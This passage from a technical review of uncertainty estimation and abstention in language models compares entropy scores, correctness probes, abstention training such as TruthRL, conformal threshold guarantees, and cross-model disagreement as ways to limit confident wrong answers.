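| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Neither score is best for every model. With Qwen3, many answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of almost zero because all the samples for a question meant the same thing. The probe gave different scores to answers within that group. Combining the two scores usually improved the risk-coverage curve, though not reliably for semantic entropy on the hardest medical questions, where the probe was difficult to calibrate.

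An uncertainty score with a good AUROC can also fail to meet strict error targets. On biomedical questions, abstaining based on Ministral's entropy scores could not bring the error rate below 15% at any useful answer rate, because too many of the most confident answers were wrong. Adding the probe lowered this minimum error rate.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale in *The Alignment Paradox*. They compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on about 22,000 factual questions. The tuned models gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. Their counts imply that 3–4% of the base models' answers above that threshold were wrong, compared with 11–26% for the tuned models. Part of the increase arises because more answers pass the threshold after tuning (24–40% of questions, up from 6–13%), so a comparison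 at equal answer rates would show a smaller gap.

Abstaining on some of these confident answers helped little. Huang and colleagues tried five defences at test time, including entropy thresholds and agreement between samples. The defences removed at most 5–8% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the right answers. For Qwen3-14B, removing 8% of the confident errors and 3% of the confident right answers would lower the error rate among answers above the threshold only from 23.5% to 22.5%. The defences caught few errors because most of these errors are stable. When they drew ten new samples per question, 68.4% of the errors recurred as the same false answer.

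The choice of baseline can also determine whether a new score appears useful. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested self-verification, in which a model checks its own answer. When a Qwen model with 7 billion weights answered 80% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, its error rate was 36.9% with ranking by average log-likelihood and 27.1% with self-verification. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, self-verification reduced the rate from 44.4% to 39.5%, but ranking by summed log-likelihood reduced it to 37.5%. A Bayesian adapter's gain over one softmax score could likewise disappear when compared with another.

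### Training a model to abstain

Developers can train a model to say "I don't know" instead of filtering its answers. One such method, TruthRL, gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. A model trained this way has a single answer rate, so comparing it with a filter is fair only if the filter's threshold is set to give the same rate.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, use that comparison to separate better answers from better declining. Let a be the answer rate and r₀ the original error rate over all questions. The error rate among answered questions is then

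r = r₀/a − G_ans − ((1 − a)/a) × G_dis.

G_ans is the net number of answers that training corrects, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, then declines 30, 24 of which it would have got wrong. G_dis is 24/30 = 0.8, and the error rate on the questions it answers is 16/70 = 22.9%. If training also corrects a net four answers, the error rate falls to 12/70 = 17.1%.

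Across three models and three question sets, TruthRL had an average G_dis of 84.3%. Filtering the original model's answers gave 59.5% when the filter ranked them by log-probability and 84.6% when it ranked them by semantic entropy. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering better, with an average G_ans of 5.1%. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model only for accuracy and then filtered its answers with a correctness probe. At equal answer rates, the filtered model's average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons.

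In their experiments, training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals, but a probe refitted to the trained model kept most of its ability to pick out errors. Separating accuracy from the ability to pick out errors would be equally useful for Bayesian adapters. BLoB answered more MathVerse questions correctly than the point estimate did, so it could have a lower risk-coverage curve even if it were no better at choosing which questions to decline.

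Terven and colleagues also found more support for a separate filter than for training the answering model. They started with Qwen3-14B and a calibrated filter based on the probability the model assigns to its answer being true. They then trained an adapter on 8,000 examples to judge whether an answer was right. On TriviaQA, across thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 and three seeds, the trained judge raised the answer rate from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Training the answering model with reinforcement learning gave no consistent gain, although each run used only 504 questions.

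As a control, Terven and colleagues used the 8,000 labels that trained the new judge to refit the original score by logistic regression. The refit only stretches and shifts the score's logit, so it cannot distinguish two answers that had the same original score. The new judge could distinguish such answers because it learned from the text of the question and answer.

### Thresholds with finite-sample guarantees

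Chow's rule relies on the stated probabilities. A user who does not trust them can instead use labelled questions to choose the threshold, aiming to keep the error rate among answered questions below a limit α. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calls this choice the central calibration problem in selective prediction.

Choosing the most permissive threshold whose observed error rate meets the limit is unreliable with small samples. If 20 answers pass a threshold and one is wrong, the observed rate is 5%, but a true rate of 20% would produce a result at least that good 7% of the time. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will meet the limit by chance.

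Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use a confidence bound to allow for both. Their procedure is:

1. Fix K candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels.
2. For each threshold, count the answers n that pass and the errors among them.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate, with a failure probability of δ/K.
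4. Choose the most permissive threshold whose bound is at most α. If none qualifies, report that the limit is unattainable.

Each bound fails with probability at most δ/K, so the probability that at least one of the K bounds fails is at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, every qualifying threshold, including the one the procedure selects, has a true error rate of at most α.

Suppose there are ten thresholds, δ = 0.05, and 500 answers pass one of the thresholds, 25 of them wrong. The Hoeffding bound adds √(log(1/0.005) / (2 × 500)) = 0.073 to the observed error rate, which gives 12.3%. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the exact binomial distribution, is about 8.1%. If the limit is 10%, the threshold qualifies under the Clopper–Pearson bound but not under the Hoeffding bound.

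Dong and Shinnou's proof does not cover the algorithm they print, because the algorithm tries every calibration score as a threshold and uses δ in place of δ/K. The proof also assumes that the calibration questions are independent draws from one distribution. This is slightly stronger than the stated assumption of exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the questions is equally likely.

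Under these conditions, the guarantee holds for any uncertainty score, however poor. If a model is wrong on 30% of questions and its score is unrelated to correctness, the true error rate is 30% at every threshold. With a limit of 10%, the procedure will almost always find no acceptable threshold, and the model will answer no questions. The guarantee also holds for an underdispersed posterior, but more errors appear near the top of the ranking, so the qualifying threshold is stricter and the model answers fewer questions.

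Certifying a limit on the error rate requires labelled data. With ten thresholds and δ = 0.05, a limit of 5% takes at least 104 answers that pass the threshold, all correct, and a limit of 1% takes at least 528. These questions must not have been used to train the adapter or tune its prior, since the model would do unusually well on them. Needing these held-out labels weakens the case for Bayesian adapters when labels are scarce.

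*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to control the answer rate instead. It sets the threshold at a quantile of the uncertainty scores on n calibration questions. If a new question is exchangeable with these and no scores are tied, the model answers it with a probability between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), where 1 − α is now the chosen answer rate. Setting the threshold doesn't require correct answers to the calibration questions.

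Xu and colleagues then use Bayes' rule to bound the probability that a given answer is right:

P(right | answered) ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × (share right in calibration).

Here 1 − β is a lower bound on the probability that the model keeps a correct answer. Suppose the model answers 60% of 1,000 calibration questions correctly, the chosen answer rate is 70%, and the model keeps 90% of its correct answers. The bound is then 77%. However, the derivation treats accuracy on the calibration questions as the model's true accuracy. With 100 calibration questions and an accuracy of 60%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the bound is an estimate and not a strict finite-sample guarantee.

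Both papers aim to limit the error rate among answered questions. Some earlier methods bound the probability that the model answers and is wrong, which can be much less demanding. If a model answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong, that probability is only 5%.

### When the questions change

These guarantees no longer hold when new questions come from a different distribution. Suppose a threshold is certified to keep the error rate among answered questions at or below 10%, and the true rate is 5% on familiar questions but 30% on a new subject. If half the answered questions come from the new subject, the overall error rate is 17.5%. The threshold does not adjust to this change, and the change cannot be detected without new labels.

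A posterior that becomes more uncertain on the new subject could limit the errors. If it led the model to decline a random 80% of the new questions that it would otherwise have answered, the overall error rate would be 9.2%. But that depends on how the posterior behaves on unfamiliar inputs, which the calibration set does not measure. In the detection tests described earlier, one ensemble's members disagreed less on unfamiliar subjects than on familiar ones.

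Terven and colleagues observed this kind of failure when they fitted all their calibration on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to NQ-Open, a set of questions from real users. Their judge still did better than the original filter, but its average reward was negative, so declining every question would have scored higher.

Even without a shift, an overall guarantee can hold while one group has a high error rate. If 90% of answered questions are on common subjects, with a 4% error rate, and 10% are on rare subjects, with a 40% error rate, the overall error rate is 7.6%, which meets a limit of 10%. Protecting users who ask about the rare subjects requires a separate threshold for each group, and enough labelled questions from each group to set it.

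### Errors that every draw shares

All draws from an adapter posterior share the same pretrained weights and fine-tuning data, so they can make the same mistake. If every draw gives a wrong answer a probability of at least 0.95, the average is also at least 0.95, and with c = 0.2 the model gives that answer instead of abstaining. For a yes/no question, the mutual information is then at most about 0.02, so a filter that uses it would not flag the mistake either.

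Sometimes the approximation is too narrow, and a wider one would include adapters that disagree. It may have to be very wide. For example, a wrong answer with a mean logit of 6 falls below the 0.8 threshold only if the logit variance exceeds about 45.

In other cases the exact posterior has the same error. If the training labels repeat a misconception, more data of the same kind raises its posterior probability. The prior may also keep every plausible adapter close to a false belief from pretraining. More accurate sampling does not correct these errors. In Di Sipio's HMC experiment, where the posterior over the head was close to exact, the model was still highly confident in a wrong answer to one question.

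Comparing different models can expose some of these errors. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) uses five models with 7 to 9 billion weights from different developers. It measures disagreement as the similarity of one model's answers to each other minus their average similarity to the other models' answers. If a model always repeats the same answer, its self-similarity is 1. If that answer's average similarity to the other models' answers is 0.3, the disagreement is 0.7, although sampling from the first model alone would show no uncertainty.

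Among the answers each model gave most consistently, wrong ones had significantly more disagreement between models than right ones. Adding this disagreement to the model's own inconsistency improved both error ranking and abstention over ten tasks, using the same number of samples (two from each of five models instead of ten from one). These results are indirect evidence for adapters, but Hamidieh and colleagues warn that noise-perturbed copies of a single model can disagree too little even when that model is wrong. Draws from a narrow Gaussian around one adapter are very similar to such copies. Models from different developers are a better check, though they also train on overlapping text and can repeat the same misconceptions.

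Shared errors set a minimum risk on the risk-coverage curve. Suppose a model answers 400 questions with a confidence of at least 0.99 and gets 40 of them wrong, and its confidence does not distinguish right from wrong within that group. Its error rate stays at about 10% however few of the 400 it answers. A threshold certified to keep the error rate within 5% would almost never exist, and rescaling the confidence would not create one. Lowering the minimum risk requires either a change in training or information from outside the posterior, such as a correctness probe or a second model. Huang and colleagues limited how far preference training could widen the gap between the logits of competing answers, which reduced the number of confident errors by up to 35%.
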